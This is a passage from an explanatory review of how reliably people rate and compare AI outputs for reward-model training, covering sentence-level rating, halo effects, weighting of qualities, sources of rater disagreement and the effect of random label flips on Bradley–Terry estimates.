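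An earlier study fits this explanation. According to Bologna and colleagues, *LongEval* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that raters agreed more on faithfulness, meaning whether a summary stays true to its source, when they judged long summaries in smaller pieces. Faithfulness, like correctness, can be checked one claim at a time.

But agreement on correctness may also have risen because the physicians had little to disagree about. The average correctness score per sentence was 0.98 out of 1 for GPT-4's answers and 0.99 for the doctors' answers. Two people who each marked a random 96.5% of sentences correct would agree about 93% of the time, as often as the physicians did. A kappa of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that the physicians could agree on which sentences were wrong.

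The format also changed which answers looked best. When physicians rated whole answers, the doctors' answers scored only 0.78 for correctness, while GPT-4's scored 0.92. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook length and polish for correctness. If so, rating by sentence removes a bias, but it could also miss a real fault, because every sentence in a short answer can be true even if the answer omits something essential.

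### Effort, confidence and consistency

The physicians took an average of 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 239 seconds to rate it whole. They also found the instructions for rating by sentence harder to follow (2.56 against 3.05 on a five-point scale of ease). In a survey at the end, they reported more mental demand (4.50 against 4.00 out of 7) and more effort (4.83 against 4.00) with the sentence format, but they felt slightly more successful (6.33 against 6.00) and less frustrated (1.50 against 2.50). Only six physicians answered the survey, so these differences are at most suggestive.

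The physicians' stated confidence was nearly the same in both formats, 3.40 out of 5 by sentence and 3.37 for whole answers. They gave one confidence rating per answer for all three qualities, so greater confidence about correctness could have cancelled out doubts about relevance. Either way, a developer who monitored only confidence would have missed the steep fall in agreement on relevance.

To save time, Bologna and colleagues suggest rating three sentences per answer, which takes about as long as rating the answer as a whole. Scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on six. Much of that correlation comes from overlap, because the three sentences are among the six. It would be about 0.71 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. Three sentences may be enough to compare systems across hundreds of answers, but not to establish that a particular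 answer is free of errors, since a random three out of six will miss a single wrong sentence half the time.

At the end of the study, each physician judged six of the earliest answers again.

| Quality | Same rating again, whole answer | Same rating again, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Relevance | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Communicates risks | 47.2% | 66.7% |

Rating correctness by sentence instead of by whole answer raised the physicians' agreement with one another but lowered their consistency with their own earlier ratings. By sentence, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time but with themselves only 86.4% of the time. This is odd because raters should match their own earlier ratings at least as often as they match other people's. The six answers may have been unusually hard, or the physicians' standards may have shifted during the study. The percentages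 for whole answers come from only 36 repeated judgments each, and Bologna and colleagues base no recommendations on them.

All these judgments were ratings, not comparisons. It isn't obvious how to compare two outputs sentence by sentence, because two answers to the same question rarely have matching sentences. A developer would have to pair up sentences that make the same point, or have raters judge each answer's sentences separately and then combine the results.

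### Clip length

Video comparisons don't have this problem, because a developer can cut two clips to the same length. But clips can be too short. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped training more per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand the situation in a very short clip, so cutting it further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time was roughly proportional to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

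The usual version of the Bradley–Terry model for clips adds up the value of every moment. Suppose one behaviour is better than another by 0.05 points per frame, and perception is no noisier for long clips than for short ones. Over 10 frames, the quality gap is 0.5 and a rater picks the better clip 62% of the time. Over 40 frames, the gap is 2 and the rater picks it 88% of the time. The long clip would then be more informative even per frame. Christiano and colleagues did not find this, possibly because perception is noisier for longer clips.

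If the noise instead doubles when the clip becomes four times as long, the rater picks the better clip 73% of the time. One long comparison is then worth about 3.3 short ones, although it shows four times as much video. The noise could grow this way if raters miss or forget part of a longer clip.

Some behaviours are also impossible to judge from a brief moment. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used human comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. One figure that had learned to "walk" was running, because both feet left the ground at the same time. A rater who saw only part of a stride could easily miss this.

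Longer clips may not help once both behaviours are nearly right. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people judge each pair of clips, and compared their labels with ones computed from the task's scoring formula. The two worked about equally well until the last of ten rounds of feedback. The table shows the scores of figures trained on these labels after that round, as a share of the score of a figure trained directly on the formula.

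| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on computed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 53% | 60% |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide training when the clips are close to the target behaviour, much as raters of text struggle with similar outputs. The evidence is mixed, because human labels matched the formula less often in the last two rounds on walking, but slightly more often on standing and running. The formula was also the measure of success, so human labels would have looked worse even if people saw the differences clearly but had a different idea of good walking.

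### Judging one quality at a time

Raters can also judge a single quality of the whole output. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. They first rated overall similarity. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for similarity in meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written and laid out).

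| | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between raters | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Two raters within one point | 78.1% | 81.5% | 84.1% |
| Same rating on repeat | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

Asking about form alone raised agreement considerably, but asking about meaning alone did not. Much of form is visible at a glance, such as whether an answer uses lists. Pairs in which both answers used lists, or neither did, tended to get higher ratings for similarity of form (a correlation of 0.59). The researchers had also edited some answers to vary their headings, bullet points and stock phrases. Correlations tend to rise when the items differ more, so the gap between form and meaning would probably be smaller on unedited answers.

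One pair shows why meaning is harder to rate. Both answers explained that a "linear graph" is a chain of points joined by lines. One was long, with headings and formulas, and the other was a few short paragraphs. All three raters gave the pair the lowest score for similarity of form, but for meaning they gave it 4, 3 and 2. The short answer also contains a wrong definition that would fit a closed loop, and a rater who overlooks this mistake or thinks it minor will find the meanings more alike. "Meaning" is a narrower question than "overall", but the rater still has several things to weigh.

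When raters saw a pair again, they gave the same rating for meaning about as often as for form, although they agreed with one another much less about meaning. This suggests that each rater had a fairly stable personal standard for what counts as the same meaning. The evidence is weak because each person rated only three pairs twice, sometimes with as few as 12 items between the two ratings. The 95% confidence interval for how often raters gave the same rating again is about 60–91% for meaning and 47–82% for overall similarity.

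Judging similarity is also different from judging which output is better. Two people can agree that one answer uses bullet points and the other doesn't, and still disagree about which layout is better.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers to medical questions in their own specialty. The answers came from three general-purpose AI models and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors whose maker also ran the survey and paid the participants. For each pair, the physicians gave separate verdicts on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

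Agreement was modest even on these narrower questions. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for ease of verification. The corresponding agreement rates were all between 74% and 77%, but two verdicts counted as agreeing if they were within one step on the five-point scale, such as "about equal" and "somewhat better".

These kappas are close to the 0.268 and 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found for general preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and the physicians gave no overall verdict to use as a baseline. Still, matching experts to questions and asking about one quality at a time did not produce high agreement. Part of the reason may be that the median physician took 127 seconds to submit all five verdicts, which leaves little time to check facts in two medical answers.

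### Spillover between qualities

Separate questions are useful only if raters can judge each quality independently. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression, or one striking quality, affects people's judgments of other qualities. If a rater marks an answer as inaccurate because it is badly written, the accuracy question adds no information about accuracy.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an obvious flaw in an output affects how raters judge its other qualities. Crowdworkers checked AI outputs for ten kinds of error, such as irrelevance, factual mistakes and self-contradiction. In some pairs, one of the outputs was the model's reply to a different prompt. Such a reply is obviously irrelevant, but it is no more likely than any other to contain false statements or contradict itself. The crowdworkers reported more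 factual errors and contradictions in these replies, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

Tone had a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so there was less in them to get wrong.

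*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* describes a smaller test with a more encouraging result. The researchers gave both answers in each of three pairs the same formatting features, including headings, bullet points and stock openings, though their content was quite different. If similar form affected how raters judged meaning, they should have rated the meanings as more alike than in ordinary pairs with different content.

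| | Ordinary pairs with different content | Three pairs with matched formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.72 | 3.92 |
| Meaning | 2.62 | 2.08 |
| Overall | 2.13 | 2.42 |

The raters noticed the matching form but did not find the meanings more alike. Only the ratings of overall similarity went up slightly, and these were supposed to reflect presentation as well as content. Three pairs are too few to be conclusive, and their content may have differed more than that of the ordinary pairs. But the contrast with the crowdworkers makes sense. Anyone can read two answers and see whether they say different things, but checking a fact takes research, and people who skip it have to rely on cues such as tone.

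Spillover may also have affected the physicians' comparisons. Two thirds of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the answers without their citations but still had to say which answer had the more authoritative sources. OpenEvidence did better on this question than on any other. Its share of wins was 38.8 percentage points above its share of losses, compared with 24.7 points for accuracy. Some answers name medical guidelines in the text, which gave the physicians some evidence about the sources. But they may also have inferred that an answer had good sources because the answer itself seemed good.

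Their verdicts on accuracy also varied with length. Claude Opus 4.8's share of wins on accuracy was 7 percentage points above its share of losses when it gave the longer answer, and 21 points below when it gave the shorter one. The other three systems showed the same pattern. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or judgments of other qualities may have affected the verdicts on accuracy, which Feng and colleagues did not test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to lengthen answers without changing their accuracy.

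### Recombining partial judgments

Even if raters could separate the qualities perfectly, developers would still have to combine the verdicts. A standard reward model gives each output one score, so someone must decide how much greater clarity makes up for lower accuracy. Raters who agree on every quality can still disagree about this weighting.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which seven people read two answers to the question of why a second batch of pancakes browns faster. Answer A says in one sentence that the pan is already hot. Answer B takes three paragraphs and also covers leftover oil and the type of pan. All seven found A more concise and B deeper, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B.

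The study had 21 such pairs, chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them. The seven people agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and on 92.8% of questions about single attributes. That difference probably exaggerates how much people agree about separate qualities. The questions asked which answer had more of something, such as conciseness, not which was better. Cao and colleagues also selected two or three attributes per pair and left out cases in which someone gave no verdict. On two control pairs, agreement was 100% on overall choices and 84.7% on the attributes.

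The AI judges in the same study rated a much longer list of 87 attributes, and they agreed less on those that are harder to check. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. The seven people may likewise have been nearly unanimous because they were asked about things that are easy to see.

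Raters who see the same differences between two outputs can still often disagree about which is better overall, because they weight those differences differently. Suppose two raters both see A as ahead by 1 point on brevity and B as ahead by 1 point on depth. The first gives brevity a weight of 2 and depth a weight of 1, so the overall gap is 1 in favour of A. Under Bradley–Terry, this rater picks A 73% of the time. The second rater has the opposite weights and picks A 27% of the time. The two agree on only 39% of such comparisons, compared with 50% if both chose at random.

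Developers can set the weights themselves. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes an influential way to do this. People marked different types of error in parts of an answer. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each type and added up the scores using weights they chose. Changing the weights changed the kind of answers the language model learned to give. OpenAI made a similar choice, in words instead of numbers, when it told InstructGPT's raters which qualities to put first.

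The alternative is to infer the weights from overall preferences. Cao and colleagues kept each AI judge's verdicts on the 87 attributes and looked for the weights that best predicted the overall labels in 17 datasets, most of them based on human preferences. This raised the judges' average accuracy on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets tested in more detail, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

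This method still needs overall comparisons, so it doesn't avoid their problems. If raters disagree about what matters, the fitted weights are a compromise between them. The weights also depend on the dataset. In one, the wordier answer won more often than it lost, and in another it lost more often. The attributes also don't capture everything. Two AI judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of the cases where they agreed on every attribute on which both had a stable verdict, counting only cases with at least 20 such attributes.

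Unreliable judgments of a quality can also distort its weight. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another give overall scores, then calculated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. That effect may be underestimated, because the crowdworkers who marked errors missed many factual ones, and a poorly measured quality usually gets a smaller weight than it should. The result therefore doesn't establish that people care little about facts. The crowdworkers marking errors agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on the AC1 coefficient) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot and also rare.

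It also matters whose preferences the weights come from. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, evaluate AI systems that write literature reviews in ten academic fields. They fit separate weights for each field, because a good physics review, for instance, relies on equations while a good sociology review relies on narrative. Their formula is Bradley–Terry with the quality gap split into parts:

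P(A beats B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

Each d is the difference between the two reviews on one quality, each w is that quality's weight, and σ is the logistic function. Guo and colleagues call the weights aligned with expert preferences, but they fitted the weights to preferences from an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro. They then checked the resulting scores against the judgments of 30 experts. This check can show that the scores are roughly right overall, but three experts per field are too few to show whether experts in that field would agree on the weights.

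Combining judgments of single sentences also requires a rule, and the rule affects how often raters agree. Suppose an answer has six correct sentences and each rater independently misjudges 3% of sentences. Two raters will agree on 94% of the sentences. If an answer fails whenever one sentence is marked incorrect, each rater will wrongly fail 17% of such answers, and the two will agree on only 72% of the verdicts. Averaging the six ratings would reduce the effect of a single mistake, but an answer with one dangerous sentence could still score five out of six.

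In Bologna and colleagues' study, agreement on correctness hardly fell when they combined the sentences, from a kappa of 0.90 to 0.88. Many of the disagreements may have been between "correct" and "neutral", which would not affect a verdict that depends only on incorrect sentences.

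## What disagreement means

Zhang and colleagues give an example from MultiPref of raters disagreeing about which output was better. The prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One output discussed factors to consider, such as style, in 356 words, while the other was a 53-word answer that it depends on personal preference.

When raters disagree, some may have made a mistake, or they may have wanted different things from an answer. They may also have had no real preference and picked an output because the task required it. More careful raters would make fewer mistakes, but they would still differ in taste. If raters had no preference, neither more care nor averaging their choices can reveal one.

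In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the usual practice: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining raters' conflicting answers recovers the right one. People who attribute disagreement to error accept all three assumptions, while those who see it as a real difference between raters mainly reject the third. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first two often fail as well.

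### Error around a shared answer

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label. Treating disagreement as noise assumes that every item has such a label, and that some raters miss it because they lose concentration, slip or misunderstand the guidelines. If raters are right more often than not and their mistakes are unrelated, the most common answer is more likely to be right than any one rater's answer. On this view, developers should take a majority vote, have raters discuss their disagreements, or set aside the hardest items. Kraus and Kroll accept this reasoning for tasks such as counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, where two different counts can't both be right.

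The necklace pair has a true label only if some standard makes one output better. Suppose raters are instructed to prefer the output that better helps the user decide, and that is the long one. A rater who picked the short one may not have finished reading the long one.

Raters do skip text. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what they read and for how long. Participants were especially likely to skip the later parts of outputs. The blurring made reading more laborious, so raters may skip less in ordinary work. Skipping can be reasonable when the first few lines show that an output is bad.

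Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the output they eventually chose in 38% of cases and the rejected one in 25%. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement. Reading slowly and switching often between the prompt and the outputs were associated with lower agreement, which looks more like hesitation than carelessness. People also disagreed after reading for a long time, so inattention can't explain all disagreement.

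Raters also miss mistakes. In data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, one rater gave a reply 47 out of 100 and later gave it 1, although it just repeated the user's question word for word. The rater probably hadn't read the reply when giving it 47. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of outputs that raters disagreed on, and found errors in the outputs in 14% of the pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Not all of these disagreements come from a rater missing an error, because two raters can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

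Some raters use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) broke this story in the news outlet 404 Media on 22 September. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid using AI, but one contractor said people did it "all the time" and lost their jobs for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, a company that employed two of the contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

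According to the documents, the people who check contractors' work are not allowed to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. Contractors told Cox that checkers look for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. These accounts come from a handful of people, so they don't establish how common AI use is among contractors, or how often contractors use it to choose between outputs rather than just to write comments.

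Agreement rates are a poor way to detect raters who copy a model's judgments, because raters who copy the same model agree with one another. Suppose two people agree 70% of the time, and each agrees with a particular model 75% of the time. If a fifth of raters secretly copy that model, overall agreement rises to 72.8%, so the dataset looks more reliable even though it contains fewer human judgments.

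Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. If honest raters agree 70% of the time, someone who reverses every honest choice would match them only 30% of the time. Comparisons with a known answer would expose this sabotage, but repeating a comparison would not, because the saboteur would be as consistent as an honest rater.

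### Real differences between raters

For more subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement is often worth keeping. Some judgments, such as whether a sentence is sexist, depend on a rater's own beliefs and experiences. Written rules cannot fully define such concepts without departing from what people mean by them, so reasonable people will label the same item differently, and no single label is correct. A majority vote then discards information about people. Kraus and Kroll add that raters also make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks, so not every dissenting answer is worth keeping.

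A study of television violence shows what can go wrong when researchers insist on agreement. Its detailed rules produced high agreement among raters but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

Preference data include tasks with a right answer, such as arithmetic problems, and tasks without one, such as a MultiPref prompt asking for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Zhang and colleagues read response pairs that raters disagreed on and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories.

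| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing against complying | 5% | 4% |
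| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Format and unclear prompts were also common, although errors were slightly more common than unclear prompts in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes cause most disagreement and mistakes cause much less.

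The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers developed the categories on 100 split pairs from each dataset, and three of them independently coded 50 new pairs from each. Even if a percentage is based on 100 pairs, a reported 38% could be anywhere from 29% to 48%. The coders agreed moderately, with a kappa of about 0.59 for choosing exactly the same set of causes.

The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the outputs, without asking the raters, so their taxonomy is better evidence of what raters could reasonably disagree about than of what made them disagree. For example, most pairs of outputs probably differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees. To show that length causes disagreement, the researchers would need to also code unanimous pairs and find that large differences in length are rarer there.

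Raters with the same tastes can also disagree because they read the prompt differently. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one output, the model introduced itself as a robust server. In the other, it displayed a command line and waited for input. A rater who thinks the user wants a simulation will pick the command line, and one who thinks the user wants a character speaking will pick the introduction. For the necklace, raters may differ on whether the user wants a quick verdict or help choosing.

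*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts and summarise what they think the user is asking for before rating the responses. If two contractors choose different winners and their summaries also differ, they may disagree about what the user is asking for rather than about what makes a good answer.

Other differences come from raters' values. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement about harm has structure and is not just noise.

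But these traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Much of the variation is between mild and serious prompts, so traits must explain a larger share of the disagreement between people than these figures suggest, though probably still a small one. The rest of the disagreement could come from values the survey did not measure, or from noise.

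### Several acceptable outputs

Raters may also disagree about two outputs when both are good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, formed in 1963. Raters comparing the two dates have to pick one, even if they would accept either.

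Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts about local issues, such as language and religion. For each prompt, three judges marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two judges accepted more than one response. Picking a single winner for those prompts would discard a response that most of the judges found acceptable.

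The 79% follows almost entirely from how often people accepted responses, which they did in 625 of 963 judgments (65%). If each judgment independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, at least two of three judges would accept a given response 72% of the time. At least two of the three responses would reach that threshold on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore shows that people found most responses acceptable, but it is not evidence that different cultural viewpoints supported different responses.

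Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt made some responses look much less popular than they were. The response in position A won 57 prompts and the one in position C won 14, although most judges accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, and breaking those ties in favour of A would produce much the same pattern.

The written justifications are better evidence of different viewpoints. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it gave realistic options. But a judge who accepts both responses may still firmly prefer one, just as a person can find both necklace answers acceptable and much prefer the short one.

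Whether a difference counts as an error also depends on what the developer asked for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive tasks, where raters apply one shared standard, from descriptive tasks, where they give their own views. Choosing the 356-word necklace answer is a mistake if the developer told raters to prefer the shorter of two adequate answers, but not if the developer asked which answer they would rather receive. Röttger and colleagues warn that developers who don't choose between the two approaches end up with data that serve neither purpose well.

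### No settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues base their argument on survey research. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost randomly from one interview to the next. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They have also found that the distribution of answers can change greatly when people are allowed to answer "don't know".

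People also construct preferences while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build a preference from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. A constructed preference contains some information about what a person cares about, but it may change with the wording or setting.

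Ghafouri and colleagues then argue that the same thing happens when people judge AI outputs, especially on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. A rater comparing the necklace answers may never have thought about how long gift advice should be, and may pick the long one today because it looks thorough and the short one tomorrow because it is easy to read. If a rater has no preference, collecting more responses will not reveal one. If the wording determines the response, pooling many raters mostly measures the effect of the wording. Developers should therefore check whether responses reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

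Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of settings may have a weak preference for it that is worth training on. But they object that standard models treat this person the same as someone with no preference or someone who reacts to irrelevant wording.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with AI models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". One person said "Hello" on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

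Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures, such as the rater not reading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled view. They acknowledge that these counts do not show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected the cases for inconsistency.

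Two estimates of how often people's scores conflict differ widely. In the main analysis, scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges. In a check using the same similarity threshold for prompts, the figure was 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The larger set probably includes different replies to similar prompts, which people could reasonably rate differently.

The classification is also partly circular. The researchers called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference about its content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in that category, but this mostly reflects the rule and is weak evidence of what the raters were thinking.

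The rater may also have scored the same greeting differently because it appeared alongside different replies. Participants in PRISM rated up to four replies together at the start of a conversation and didn't see the number that the slider recorded. The same greeting might deserve a 10 next to three warmer ones and a 100 next to three broken ones. Kirk and colleagues concede that such scales add noise to a person's own ratings. In a comparison, the rater would only have had to choose the better of two greetings, so inconsistent scores don't necessarily mean inconsistent choices.

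### Wording and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for effects of wording in the harm ratings from *PluriHarms*, using three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases, but differed by more than 30 in 17%. One person rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0.

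Averaging over raters nearly removed the difference in ratings for one pair of prompts but not for another. In the first pair, which asked how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording may have biased raters, or they may have seen a real difference, since the prompt with the higher average also mentioned ignoring alarms. The researchers judged the requests equivalent, but that is open to dispute.

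They claim that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix reports smaller effects. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of these two results, so removing the inconsistent raters appears to change about 11% of verdicts.

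"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random groups of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues had deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to very dangerous, so a person who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones could look inconsistent. Someone who rated everything about a sensitive topic as highly harmful would look consistent, which may help explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

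Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that carelessness explains the inconsistency. They reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. This rules out constant carelessness but not occasional lapses. Another objection is that a statistical model with separate error rates for each rater and item could account for the inconsistency. They answer that the developer would still need to know whether the noise came from a missing preference or from one that depends on wording, because the two need different remedies. They say it remains an open question whether these problems are common enough to harm finished models.

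### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Asking the same raters to compare the necklace pair again would show whether their choices reflect stable tastes and interpretations or wavering. If they waver, researchers could have them read both outputs slowly before choosing again. Most raters should then settle on the same output if carelessness caused the split, but their choices should keep varying if they had no preference.

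Rewording the question would test for constructed preferences. Researchers could ask one group of raters which output is more helpful and another which one assists the user more effectively, phrases that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as equivalent. Raters with a real preference for short answers should favor them under both wordings. If raters tend to pick the long output under one wording and the short one under the other, they are probably forming their preference from the wording of the question.

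Neither test would reveal that raters understand "helpful" differently. If one rater takes it to mean "informative" and always picks the longer output, while another takes it to mean "quick to use" and always picks the shorter one, both will look perfectly reliable. To detect the difference, researchers have to ask raters what they took the word to mean and what they thought the user wanted.

| Cause of the split | Same comparison again | Equivalent wording | Raters' explanations |
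|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Choices vary, but converge with care | No consistent shift | Same standard |
| Taste or values | Choices stay the same | Choices stay the same | Same reading, different priorities |
| Reading of the prompt or criterion | Choices stay the same | May shift if the new words are clearer | Different readings |
| Non-attitude | Choices vary, even with care | No consistent shift | Vague or changing reasons |
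| Constructed preference | Choices vary with the setting | Choices shift with the words | Reasons follow whatever stands out |

Real results will rarely fit one row, because a group of raters can include several kinds of people. Suppose the raters split evenly on the necklace pair and 75% repeat their choice. Half of them might have a firm preference while the other half choose at random, or everyone might have a moderate preference and follow it 85% of the time.

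Asking a third time wouldn't help, because in either case 62.5% of raters would make the same choice all three times. After four rounds, 56% would do so in one case and 53% in the other, so telling the two apart would take thousands of raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68.0% of their choices after three days, which is also compatible with many mixtures of firm preferences, weak ones and none. Explanations and rewording can narrow the possibilities much faster than further repetition.

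Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating some items would add 5–10% to the cost of collecting data. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each costs $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to measure individual consistency. Adding tests of rewording would bring the extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study that also interviews raters about how they understood the criteria would add at least 50%.

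## What unreliable comparisons do to training

A reward model can learn from data in which many individual judgments are wrong, because training averages over tens of thousands of comparisons. The number of errors matters less than whether they are random. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if raters share a bias, the model learns it and its scores reflect it.

### Random flips

Suppose a rater would pick output A with probability P, but misclicks and lapses reverse some of the recorded labels. The share of reversed labels is the flip rate, e. If the flips are random, a label favours A either because the rater preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or because the rater preferred B and it flipped:

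P_observed = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.2, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what flips do in general:

P_observed − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(P − 0.5)

The distance between each probability and one half shrinks by the same factor. As long as e is below 0.5, the output that most people prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the output that fewer people prefer wins most of the comparisons.

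If unreliable comparisons lower the probability that raters prefer the better output from 0.9 to 0.74, the two outputs stay in the same order, but the quality gap inferred under Bradley–Terry shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True gap | Inferred gap, 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

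Flips shrink wide gaps the most. If 20% of comparisons are flipped, A can win at most 80% of the recorded comparisons, so its inferred lead cannot exceed 1.39, however much better it is.

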